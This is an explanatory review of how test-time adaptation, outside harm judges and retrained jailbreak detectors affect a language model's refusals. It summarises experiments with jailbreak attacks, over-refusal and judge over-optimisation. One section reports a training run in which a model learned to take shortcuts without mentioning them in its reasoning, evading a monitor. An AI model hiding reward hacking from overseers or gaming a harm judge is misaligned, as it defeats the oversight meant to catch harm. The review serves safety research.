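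In mathematics, most of the rewards can still be correct when the majority answer is wrong. Suppose that 11 of the 64 answers agree on the same wrong number, 2 are right, and the other 51 are spread over different wrong numbers. The label is wrong, but the 51 scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0, so about 80% of the rewards are correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". At the start of training on AIME 2024, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the labels were.

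One could read too much into the 92%, because in the example only the 11 wrong answers earn a reward, and the update makes them more likely. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer can gain a larger share of the vote with each round, and proposes checking answers with tools. This suits mathematics, but a calculation cannot show whether a reply is harmful.

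Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, work out what extra votes can fix. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability ρ, and there are m votes. The chance that the sampled majority differs from the answer the model favours is at most

> exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

This shrinks quickly as m grows, so more votes make the label more stable. But if ρ is below ½, the model favours the wrong answer, and more votes make the wrong label more likely. We can't tell which case applies from the vote count, since the model could give the same answer 60 times out of 64 whether it is right or wrong.

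Wang and colleagues also ran TTRL on five small models and six benchmarks. Training collapsed in 3 of the 30 combinations, compared with 11 for a method that rewards confidence instead. Some other runs went badly without being marked as collapsed. One model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9% under TTRL. These results were measured at the end of a fixed training budget rather than at each model's best point. This is the fairer test because an operator without labels would not know when to stop training.

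### Use in released systems

As of late 2026, developers generally freeze a language model's weights before release. Wang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, call conventional post-training "predominantly offline", and Niu and colleagues describe freezing a model after deployment as the traditional approach.

The TTRL experiments also differ from live service because the models train many times on a small, fixed set of questions. Zuo and colleagues leave continuous streams to future work.

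### Why voting amplifies existing behaviour

There are no lucky hits when the model can only refuse or answer. If most of the 64 replies to a harmful request are harmful, every harmful reply gets a reward and every refusal gets none, so all 64 rewards are wrong.

Suppose that the replies are independent and that the system sorts them correctly into refusals and harmful answers. The chance of a harmful majority then rises steeply around the halfway point:

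| Chance that a single reply is harmful | Chance that more than half of 64 are harmful |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 4% |
| 45% | 18% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 55% | 75% |
| 60% | 93% |
| 70% | over 99.9% |

(At 50%, the figure is below one half because about one vote in ten is a tie.)

Each update then moves the model further in the direction of the vote. Let z again be the refusal logit and p the probability of refusing. If refusals win, the expected reward is p, whose slope with respect to z is p(1 − p), so a step of size η changes the logit to

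> z + η p(1 − p)

If harmful answers win the vote, the plus sign becomes a minus. Suppose a model answers two requests harmfully 40% and 60% of the time, and each vote goes the more likely way. After five steps of size 1, the rates of harmful answers are 19% and 81%. Entropy minimisation pushes the rates in the same directions, but its push falls to zero when the model is evenly split, whereas training on the majority answer pushes hardest there, towards whichever side happened to win the vote.

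A model's average harmful-answer rate is therefore a poor predictor of how voting will change it. A model with a rate of 30% might answer each harmful request 30% of the time, in which case nearly every vote favours refusal. Or it might always answer 30% of the requests and always refuse the rest. Every vote is then unanimous, so no reply scores above the average and the model learns nothing.

The models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused most harmful requests in high-resource languages but answered more than half in low-resource ones. If these averages held for each request, training on the majority answers would strengthen refusals in high-resource languages and weaken them further in the low-resource languages that needed repair.

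### TTRL on mixed prompts

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) measured how TTRL affects refusals. They trained five instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on AMC problems. Each run lasted 250 steps, with eight prompts per step, 64 votes per prompt and no penalty for moving away from the source model. In other runs they mixed in harmful prompts or ordinary instructions, about six for every ten mathematics problems. These runs lasted 350 steps so that the models saw about as much mathematics as in the first runs.

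The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful, before and after training, on held-out prompts from JailbreakV-28k, a collection of prompts designed to get past refusals. The harmful prompts used in training came from the same collection.

| Model | Mathematics only | With harmful prompts | With ordinary instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27 → 24 | 27 → 5 | 27 → 38 |
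| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22 → 21 | 22 → 10 | 22 → 25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 → 7 | 9 → 2 | 9 → 22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 → 4 | 5 → 1 | 4 → 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 3 |

Training on mathematics alone made little difference. Khattar and colleagues tested it on three collections of harmful prompts, and in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and collection, the rate moved by 6 points or less. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%.

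Adding harmful prompts usually strengthened refusals. The rate of harmful answers fell in 13 of the 15 combinations and stayed the same in one. It rose only for Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 82% to 94%, on prompts that other researchers had tuned to break Llama 3 8B. The model was already answering most of these prompts, so most votes presumably rewarded harmful answers.

The smaller changes deserve little weight because the baselines varied between experiments. Before training, Llama 3.2 1B's rate on WildJailbreak was 20% in the mathematics-only experiment and 6% in the one with harmful prompts, possibly because the held-out prompts differed.

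#### Ordinary instructions

The result with ordinary instructions is the most worrying for a deployed assistant, because such instructions make up most of its traffic. Training on only about 50 of them, drawn from a public dataset, raised the harmful-answer rate in all five models. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the votes reward following instructions, and that this makes the models more compliant in general.

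The refuse-or-answer example assumed this kind of coupling, in which confident answers to benign requests lowered a bias shared with a harmful request. Training on mathematics problems did not have this effect, even though they are also benign and the models answer them without refusing. Perhaps a worked solution has too little in common with a reply to a harmful request. If so, the danger depends on the kind of benign requests the model receives, and a safety test that adapts the model only on mathematics would miss it.

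#### Smaller gains in mathematics

Mixing in other prompts also reduced or erased the models' gains in mathematics. The table shows accuracy on AMC in per cent.

| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | With harmful prompts | With ordinary instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
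| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 9.5 |

Llama 3.2 3B ended up worse than it started. Llama 3 8B fell to 0% with the prompts tuned to break it. In the training logs, models reused stock phrases. One model often called the question a classic problem with the answer 0, whatever the question was.

That looks like the start of a collapse. Khattar and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so some of the drop in harmful answers may come from models giving the same few replies to every prompt.

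### Why refusals win votes

Amplification cannot fully explain the results. In three of the 15 combinations with harmful prompts, the model answered more than half of the prompts before training. After training, that rate rose from 82% to 94% in one combination, barely changed in another (90% to 88%), and fell from 74% to 0% in the third.

Khattar and colleagues explain this by how TTRL extracts answers. It was built for mathematics, so it treats the last token of each reply as its answer and counts how often each token occurs. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, whereas harmful replies end in many different ways. Suppose 17 of 64 replies are refusals and 47 are harmful. If 15 of the refusals end with the same token and no more than 8 of the harmful replies share one, the refusals' token is the most common answer, with about a quarter of the replies, and every harmful reply gets a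 reward of 0.

If this is right, the protection is an unintended result of how the votes are counted. A system that grouped replies by meaning, as a developer might reasonably want for open-ended questions, would count 47 votes to 17 in favour of the harmful answer.

The explanation is plausible but not settled. In preliminary runs, Khattar and colleagues gave every reply without a number the same empty label. Refusals and many harmful replies should then have counted as the same answer, yet refusals grew stronger in some of these runs, though not consistently. (Harmful instructions often come as numbered steps, which might have set them apart.)

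Khattar and colleagues also tried withholding all rewards when the majority answer was not a number. For Qwen2.5 0.5B with harmful prompts mixed in, this prevented both the change in refusals and the drop in mathematics performance. The filter only makes sense for a system whose legitimate answers are all numbers, and they conclude that simple filters like this are not enough.

### Preserving refusals during updates

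A reasonable reply to these results is that an update does not have to ignore refusals. The best evidence for this comes from ordinary fine-tuning, where developers train on prepared examples with target answers and can test the model before releasing it.

#### Replaying safety data

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of refusals as a case of forgetting and try several remedies from continual learning. The most reliable was dark experience replay (DER). Before fine-tuning, DER stores some safety examples together with the source model's raw output scores s for them. During fine-tuning it minimises

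> loss on the new data + λ × average of ‖f(x) − s‖²

where f(x) stands for the current model's scores on a stored example x, and λ sets how much the stored examples count. The model thus keeps practising its old refusals while it learns the new task.

The table shows results for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 5,000 school-level mathematics problems. In the "poisoned" runs, 10% of the training data was harmful. All figures are percentages, and over-refusal is measured on harmless prompts that look harmful.

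| Method | Harmful answers, clean data | Harmful answers, poisoned data | Over-refusal, poisoned data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 76.7 | 1.3 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| Matching the source model's activations | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |

DER needed few stored examples. Alssum and colleagues used 250, or 5% of the amount of task data, and with 50 the harmful-answer rate on poisoned data was still only 3.5%. DER also lowered mathematics accuracy on clean data by about three points and increased over-refusal considerably.

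Matching the source model's internal activations on the new data requires no stored examples and caused much less over-refusal. But when the harmful share of the data rose to 20%, the model answered 55.6% of harmful requests. With DER, it answered 4.8% even when the harmful share was 30%.

Another of the methods, A-GEM, applies the dot-product test directly. It computes the gradient of the loss on stored safety examples, g_safe, and compares it with the gradient g for the new data. If their dot product is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

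> g ← g − (g · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

In the earlier example, the harmful-answer gradient was (3, 0) and the bad proxy gradient was (−1, 1). Their dot product is −3, so the rule changes the proxy gradient to (−1, 1) + ⅓ × (3, 0) = (0, 1). A step along this new gradient still reduces over-refusal but no longer affects harmful answers. In practice, the harmful-answer rate with A-GEM stayed at 0.9% on clean data but reached 16.6% on poisoned data.

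These experiments also tested a penalty of the same form as EATA's, which discourages changes to important parameters. Applied to the parameters that mattered for safety training, the penalty only reduced the harmful-answer rate from 66.0% to 44.8% on the clean mathematics data, and replaying refusals worked far better.

#### Choosing what to learn from

Sample selection needs no safety data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that some harmless training examples damage refusals much more than others, and that the size of an example's gradient predicts which. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on different fifths of a set of 15,000 harmless instructions. The harmful-answer rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% with the fifth that had the largest gradients, to 12.7% with a random fifth, and to 5.8% with the fifth closest to the median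 gradient size.

The large gradients mostly came from examples with very short target answers, where the model would have written something longer. Training on these examples also moved the model's outputs closer to those of the pretrained model, which had not yet learned to refuse.

The method discards examples with unusually high or low loss, computes the gradients of the rest, and trains on the 20% of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median. The tests used three models that learned four tasks in a row. The table gives average harmful-answer rates as percentages.

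| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Selection by gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

The random selection shows that some of the benefit, but not most of it, comes from training on less data. Limiting the size of every gradient helped much less than leaving out the worst examples, with a rate of 31.2% on Qwen2.5 7B. The method takes 51% more computation, and Bach and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

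#### From fine-tuning to test-time adaptation

Replay looks easier to carry over than the other method, because an operator already knows the right response to a stored harmful request. Every TTRL or TLM update could include a few such requests without new labels. This would probably counteract the drift that ordinary instructions caused in Khattar and colleagues' experiments, although neither fine-tuning study tested that.

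Replay depends on the stored responses being right. Wang and colleagues add a different kind of replay to test-time reinforcement learning. When all of a model's sampled answers to a question agree, their method saves them and trains the model on them again if a later majority disagrees. This raised one model's accuracy in mathematics from 56.3% to 58.4%. But if all of the sampled answers complied with a harmful request, the method would preserve the harmful answer.

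Like EATA's penalty, replay may preserve an assistant's refusals only on requests similar to the stored ones. Teaching the assistant to refuse in Yoruba would probably require stored refusals in Yoruba, or a detector that recognises harmful requests in Yoruba and triggers training on a refusal.

Sample selection may be harder to combine with TLM, which gives the most weight to the prompts that the model predicts worst. Those prompts may well produce large gradients, which Bach and colleagues found did the most damage in fine-tuning. The comparison is loose because they trained on replies, while TLM trains on prompts. Still, the prompts that TLM learns most from could also weaken refusals the most.

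## Adapting to an outside judge of harm

An outside judge can supply the information about harm that majority votes and prompt prediction lack. The judge is a separate classifier or moderation service that scores a reply for harm, and the update uses that score as feedback. The information still comes from labelled examples, but the judge's developers collected them earlier to train it.

The refuse-or-answer model shows what this changes. Suppose the judge gives a score of s to an answer to a harmful request and 0 to a refusal. If the model refuses with probability p, the expected score is (1 − p)s, and a step of size η that lowers it changes the refusal logit to

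> z + η s p(1 − p)

The change always favours refusal, whichever response the model prefers. A harmful request that starts at z = −4 moves to −3.98 with a judge and s = 0.9, whereas entropy minimisation moved it to −4.07. The step is tiny because the model almost never refuses this request.

Answering and refusing a legitimate request both score 0, so the logit doesn't change. A harm score therefore can't reduce over-refusal. It may increase over-refusal, because harmful and legitimate requests share parameters and the score doesn't penalize refusing legitimate ones. A general-purpose judge wouldn't help the two pharmacy chains, since it would give both the same scores. Each chain would need a judge that reflects its own policy.

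The two adaptation methods below have direct evidence from language models, the largest with 20 billion parameters.

### Searching for a reply with a lower score

In *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) adjust the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that a language model converts tokens into before processing them. They don't change the model's weights or the prompt's wording. The adaptation is episodic, since every prompt starts from its ordinary embeddings.

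Their judge is OpenAI's moderation service, which scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, such as violence and self-harm. The harm score of a reply is its highest score in any category. The method, TSA, works as follows:

1. Generate a reply and score it. If the score is below 0.1, stop.
2. Make eight copies of the embeddings, add random noise to each, and generate and score a reply from every copy.
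3. Use the differences between the scores to estimate which direction lowers the score.
4. Move the embeddings a fixed distance in that direction and return to step 1, for at most ten rounds.

If X stands for the embeddings, h(X) for the score of the resulting reply, Uᵢ for the i-th pattern of noise and μ for its strength, then the estimated gradient and the update are

> g = average over i of [(h(X + μUᵢ) − h(X)) / μ] × Uᵢ
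>
> X ← X − η g / ‖g‖

For example, suppose the current reply scores 0.60, μ is 0.1, and two noisy copies produce replies that score 0.40 and 0.70. Their multipliers are −2 and +1, so the update moves the embeddings towards the first pattern of noise and, half as strongly, away from the second. This needs only replies and scores, so the operator doesn't have to compute gradients through the model or the moderation service. But the operator needs access to the embeddings, which a company that rents a model through an ordinary API doesn't have.

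After the search, every embedding was still closer to its original token than to any other. In effect, the search kept the same words but slightly changed their meanings, which was enough to change the model's replies.

The table shows how many prompts led to a reply that the moderation service flagged, before and after TSA. The adversarial prompts disguise harmful requests through role play and similar methods, while the direct prompts state them openly.

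| Model | Adversarial prompts (of 2,000) | Direct requests (of 400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 17 → 0 | 16 → 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 165 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 218 → 0 | 17 → 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini 4B | 126 → 0 | 8 → 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 278 → 59 | 42 → 14 |

Most searches took one or two rounds, though Gemma's averaged about six. Saglam and Kalogerias also ran three other defences on Llama 3.1. The best of them steers the model's internal activations. It left 85 of the adversarial prompts flagged and raised the number of flagged direct requests from 17 to 22.

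#### The same service guided and graded the search

TSA searches until the moderation service returns a score below 0.1, and the evaluation then uses the same service to judge whether the reply is harmful. The zeros in the table therefore show only that the search found replies the service accepts. Saglam and Kalogerias report no second classifier or human rating that would measure how many of those replies are harmless.

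The replies were also only 128 tokens long, roughly a hundred words. Saglam and Kalogerias argue that this is enough because any harmful passage in that span raises the score. Even if it does, a reply can open with harmless background and give the instructions later. The service also scores the reply without the request, so it could miss a short answer that is harmful only in context. It may also mistakenly give a high score to a refusal that repeats the harmful request in detail.

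A check for side effects used 210 harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, and the average harm score did not rise for any model. This doesn't rule out over-refusal, because refusals normally score low too. The stopping rule is better protection against over-refusal, because TSA leaves a prompt alone if the first reply scores below 0.1, as most of the replies to these harmless prompts did.

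It is also unclear how much the estimated gradient contributes. On Llama 3.1, a single noisy copy per round did about as well as eight. One copy only shows whether one random direction raises or lowers the score, so much of the gain might come from trying slightly different inputs until the service accepts a reply. The paper doesn't test this by comparing the method with keeping the lowest-scored reply from several noisy copies.

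#### When no nearby reply is safe

The search works only if the scores differ. If all eight noisy copies produce equally harmful replies, every multiplier is zero and the search has no direction to follow. Saglam and Kalogerias had a similar problem when they reversed the search to make replies more harmful. It failed, and they suggest that aligned models' replies already scored so low that the differences were mostly noise.

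The same reasoning applies to a model that answers a harmful request under every small change to its input. TSA seems to remedy elicitation failures, in which a small change to the input would produce a refusal. Saglam and Kalogerias write that it "amplifies existing safety alignment" but does not fully replace it. Gemma, the smallest model, is the one where the search often failed, which Saglam and Kalogerias attribute to either weak safety training or shorter embeddings that leave less room to search.

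This experiment did not include low-resource languages. The search would probably find refusals nearby for Yoruba requests of the kind that models answer about half the time, but it might not in Tajik, where Qwen2.5-14B rarely refused. The moderation service would also have to score Tajik replies accurately.

### Learning to refuse an attack after detecting it

TSA starts from scratch on every prompt and takes an average of 8 to 29 seconds whenever it has to search. A continual method could learn from the first few attacks and refuse the rest directly. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method, TIM, modeled on an immune system that resists a pathogen after meeting it once.

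TIM's judge is a detector built into the model. After each reply, the system appends a special trained token, and a small classifier uses the activations at that token to decide whether the reply is harmful. Yu and colleagues trained the detector before deployment on labelled pairs of requests and replies, including harmless requests with harmful replies, so that it would judge the reply and not the request. The training pairs contained no jailbreaks. Running the detector adds about 0.4% to the time a reply takes.

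When the detector flags a reply, TIM does the following:

1. Store the request together with a standard refusal.
2. Train a small adapter for one step to give that refusal, mixing in ordinary questions and answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.
3. Train the detector for five steps, with the flagged reply as an example of harm and the refusal as an example of safety, mixed with the original labelled pairs.

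The adapter changes only the last 15 layers, and the detector reads an earlier one, so the same text produces the same activations at the detector's layer however much the adapter has changed. This avoids the damage that Shire and Kim found when a model changed but its probe stayed frozen.

Yu and colleagues mixed attacks and ordinary requests in equal numbers. The first two attacks in the table hide the harmful request in an image, and the third puts several examples of harmful answers in the prompt. All figures are percentages.

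| Attack and model | Harmful answers, no defence | With TIM, whole stream | With TIM, second half | Over-refusal, without → with TIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FigStep, LLaVA 7B (Vicuna) | 100.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA 7B (Vicuna) | 99.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 → 2.3 |
| MM-SafetyBench, LLaVA 13B | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| I-FSJ, Llama 2 7B | 99.2 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 5.5 → 0.6 |
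| I-FSJ, Llama 3 8B | 94.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |

TIM needed fewer than ten FigStep attacks to learn to refuse the rest. A fixed warning added to the prompt also stopped every FigStep attack, but it made the 7B model refuse 14.0% of ordinary requests and the 13B model 51.2%. TIM did less well against GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request. TIM cut Llama 2's harmful-answer rate under this attack from 21.5% to 7.7%.

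These rates come from a crude test. Yu and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it began with one of a list of phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an", and as a successful attack otherwise. A model that apologised and then answered would pass. TIM trains the model to produce a standard refusal, so it is especially likely to do well on this test.

TIM also seems to learn the form of an attack more than the harm behind it. After adapting to FigStep and then freezing, the model still answered 84.3% of the MM-SafetyBench attacks. When it was adapted to MM-SafetyBench instead, no FigStep attacks succeeded. FigStep attacks share one standard text prompt, and a model could learn to refuse that prompt whatever the image contains. This wouldn't show up in the over-refusal figures, because they come from ordinary requests that don't use the attack's format.

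When the attacks changed within one stream, TIM kept adapting. Its harmful-answer rate was 1.4% on FigStep, 6.6% on the MM-SafetyBench attacks that followed, and 0% when FigStep returned, so it had kept its defense against the first attack.

#### Missed detections

When the detector misses a harmful reply, the user receives it and TIM stores nothing, so the model is unchanged when the next attack comes. In the published algorithm, the user receives the harmful reply even when the detector flags it, because TIM outputs the original reply after training on it. An operator could easily block flagged replies instead.

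TIM can work even with a mediocre detector. Against I-FSJ on Llama 3, the detector without adaptation caught only 18.2% of the harmful replies, probably because the attack's prompts were far longer than anything in its training data. Yet only 1.0% of attacks succeeded once TIM was learning. If each harmful reply has an 18.2% chance of detection, the first detection takes five or six harmful replies on average, and TIM apparently needs only a few detections to learn to resist the attack.

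Yu and colleagues say that adaptation improved this detector, citing the 40% of harmful replies it caught in the full system. That figure is probably based on very few cases. Their timing test used 520 attacks, and if this stream had as many, 1.0% would be about five harmful replies, of which the detector would have caught two.

A simpler version of TIM, which reads the model's last layer and has no special token, caught 1.5% of harmful replies on the same test, while 12.7% of the attacks succeeded. On the same assumption, it caught one of 66 harmful replies. The attacks seem to have kept working until the model learned to refuse them from that single lucky detection.

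All this assumes that the detector's misses are spread across every kind of attack. A detector that catches 18% of each kind will soon trigger learning on all of them. A detector that catches every attack of one kind and none of another might have the same average catch rate, but TIM would never learn to refuse the second kind.

#### False detections

A false detection does more lasting damage than a miss. When one occurs, TIM stores the legitimate request with a refusal and trains the model to refuse similar requests. It also trains the detector to treat the harmless reply as harmful, which makes similar false detections more likely. This is the same feedback loop that pseudo-labels create, but in the judge, and only the original labelled pairs limit it.

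On MM-SafetyBench with the 7B model, the simpler version of TIM refused 10.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 2.3% for the full method. On Llama 3, the rates were 19.7% and 0.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that the adapter alters the layer the simpler version reads, so it mislabels more ordinary replies as harmful and then trains on them. This is plausible, but the two versions also differ in the special token, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of layer.

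False detections may become a bigger problem after TIM has succeeded. The best detector in these tests flagged 0.1% of harmless replies. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, that is about ten false detections, at first a small minority of all detections. Once the model refuses the harmful requests, the detector has no harmful replies left to flag but still flags about ten harmless ones, so nearly everything TIM then learns to refuse is legitimate.

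The experiments were too short to show this. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their 520 ordinary requests would produce less than one false detection on average. The ordinary questions mixed into training might well prevent the drift, but testing that would require a much longer stream with a realistic share of attacks. A person could also review stored requests before the model trains on them, which is feasible at ten a day.

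### Choosing the lowest-scored of several replies

A simpler way to use a judge is best-of-N sampling, which samples N replies and returns the one with the lowest harm score. This is test-time scaling, not adaptation, but it shares a weakness with any method that searches for good scores.

Suppose that 1% of a model's replies to some request are harmful but mistakenly get the judge's best possible score. The system returns one of these replies whenever its sample contains any. With N sampled replies, the chance of that is 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which rises from 1% at N = 1 to about 15% at N = 16 and 47% at N = 64.

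It also helps at first, because most harmful replies get bad scores. Suppose the judge correctly recognises another 20% of replies as harmful. The system returns one of those only if all N replies are of that kind, which has probability 0.2ᴺ.

| Replies sampled | All recognisably harmful | At least one undetected harmful reply | Harmful reply returned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 21% |
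| 2 | 4% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 14.9% | 14.9% |
| 64 | under 0.1% | 47.4% | 47.4% |

Three is the best number of replies here. With more, the returned reply's average harm score keeps falling, but its actual chance of being harmful rises.

#### What experiments found

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies this pattern as "reward hacking" and compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the reply with the highest score is often one whose score is too high.

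For best-of-N and some related methods, the average true quality of the selected reply provably changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, the peak is called the *hacking threshold*.

In a controlled test, researchers used a 1.4-billion-parameter model to generate 60,000 replies to one prompt, then scored each reply. They treated the scores as true quality, except among the top-scored replies, where they made true quality fall as the score rose. Even when the score and true quality disagreed on only the top 5% of replies, best-of-N lost a good deal of quality. From about 50 samples on, a more cautious selection method achieved about 10% higher true quality than best-of-N.

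A second test was closer to practice. A reward model, a network trained to predict which reply people would prefer, stood in for true quality. Khalaf and colleagues used its preferences to train much smaller reward models as judges, sometimes with a quarter of the preferences flipped to imitate disagreement between human raters. They then used these judges to select among up to 12,600 replies to each of 800 prompts. In some runs true quality rose and then fell, as the theory allows. In others the judge was so poor that returning a random reply worked better than any selection.

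These tests measured general quality, not harm, and the models were small even by 2025 standards. The arithmetic doesn't depend on what is measured or on model size, but the effects could be quite different in size for a strong modern judge.

#### Selecting less aggressively

One remedy is to make the choice partly random. Soft best-of-N, which Khalaf and colleagues test, returns each reply with a probability that depends on its score. For a harm score s, where lower is better, the rule is

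> probability of returning a reply ∝ e^(−λs)

With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. In the example above, suppose undetected harmful replies score 0, safe replies 0.05 and detected harmful replies 0.9. With λ = 10, their relative weights are 1, 0.61 and 0.0001. The system almost never returns a detected harmful reply, and each undetected one is only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as each safe reply. With 16 replies, the system returns a harmful one about 2% of the time, compared with 14.9% for ordinary best-of-N.

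Another of their methods, best-of-Poisson, generates a random number of replies, with an average the operator chooses, and returns the best one. The average doesn't have to be a whole number, so the operator can finely tune the strength of selection.

Choosing the setting for either method requires true quality scores for some replies. HedgeTune, an algorithm proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, takes a sample of replies with both judge scores and true scores and calculates the setting at which true quality peaks. For soft best-of-N, this is the point where the judge's scores and true quality are no longer correlated among the returned replies. Up to that point, a higher judge score still means a better reply on average. The true scores can come from people or from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every request.

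Khalaf and colleagues describe this as a one-time calibration, but calibrating only once is a problem when inputs drift. If the share of undetected harmful replies in the example rose from 1% to 5%, the best number of samples would fall from three to two, and even with two samples the system would return a harmful reply about 14% of the time. An operator would need new labels to notice the increase, and those labels may be better used to keep the judge accurate.

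*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a single existing judge, leaves it unchanged, and applies pessimism to its scores during selection. It cites earlier work in which combining several judges reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, presumably because judges trained on similar data share some mistakes.

#### Accepting the first reply that is good enough

A system can also return the first reply that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the example's system would accept the 79% of replies that are safe and the 1% that are harmful but undetected. It would return a harmful reply in 1.25% of cases, however many replies it had to sample. This rate is lower than in any row of the table, because the system doesn't select the reply with the lowest score.

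TSA's stopping rule works in much the same way, which is reassuring. TSA stops as soon as a reply scores below 0.1, usually after a round or two. Each round scores nine replies, so a prompt that goes through all ten rounds has 90 replies scored, enough for serious over-optimisation if TSA pursued the lowest possible score.

But the threshold protects least on the requests where the model most needs repair. Suppose that 98% of the model's replies to a harmful request are detectably harmful, 1% are harmful but undetected, and 1% are refusals. The system rejects the 98% and returns one of the rest. Half of the returned replies would then be harmful, which is far better than the original 99%, but the judge would detect none of them.

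### When the model learns what the judge misses

Selection doesn't change the model's weights, so a mistake by the judge affects only one reply. But if the judge's score drives weight updates, the model can learn to produce whatever the judge fails to catch. The clearest recent measurement of this effect comes from training before release, not from test-time adaptation.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. By the end of training, the model used terms related to reward hacking 61% less often, but features of its solutions associated with reward hacking were 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

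In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning, rather than training in general, taught the model to stop mentioning them.

A monitor that read the reasoning would have reported large progress in this run. An assistant that kept updating on a harm score could similarly drift towards replies that give the same harmful help in wording that gets a low score. TIM is less prone to this drift than a method that rewards low scores, because its training target is always a refusal rather than whatever the detector accepts.

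## Keeping a safety classifier current with few labels

A separate safety classifier helps only while its decisions are accurate, and they become less accurate as attackers find new wordings and operators change their policies. Several recent systems update the classifier and leave the assistant unchanged. A bad update can still let harmful requests through or block legitimate ones, but the assistant's refusal behaviour stays as the developer tested it. Teaching a classifier to recognise a new kind of harm requires labelled examples, which resetting a threshold on benign prompts does not. The systems differ mainly in where they get those examples. Experiments with these classifiers use language-model traffic, mostly in simulated streams, while the theory of learning from a few labels has so far been tested on image classifiers.

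### Retraining a detector on its own labels

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. They built a dated stream of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts covering February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on prompts that get past a model's refusals. They drew ten prompts from the site for each day, choosing some in proportion to their votes, to imitate novices, and others according to how fast their votes were rising, to imitate experienced users. The other 900 jailbreaks come from online forums, with labels checked by hand, and the benign prompts come from real chatbot conversations.

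The detector is a language model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the first month of labelled prompts. Without further training, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

The remedy is to repeat three steps every week:

1. Classify the week's prompts with the current detector.
2. Add them to the training set, treating the detector's verdicts as correct.
3. Retrain on everything collected so far, and use the new detector for the following week.

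The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks detected. The last column shows the results when Piet and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a frozen language model.

| Training after the start | One month of labels, 0.1% false positives | One month, 1% | One week, 1% | One month, final layer only, 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.8 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.4 |
| Weekly, on its own labels | 99.7 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 95.6 |
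| Weekly, on human labels | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

With an initial month of labels, the detector did as well using its own labels as it did when people labelled every prompt. Piet and colleagues attribute this to slow drift, because most of each week's jailbreaks resemble ones the detector already recognises. Their stream probably exaggerates the resemblance, since its 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts come from only 76 templates filled with different harmful requests, an average of about 40 prompts per template.

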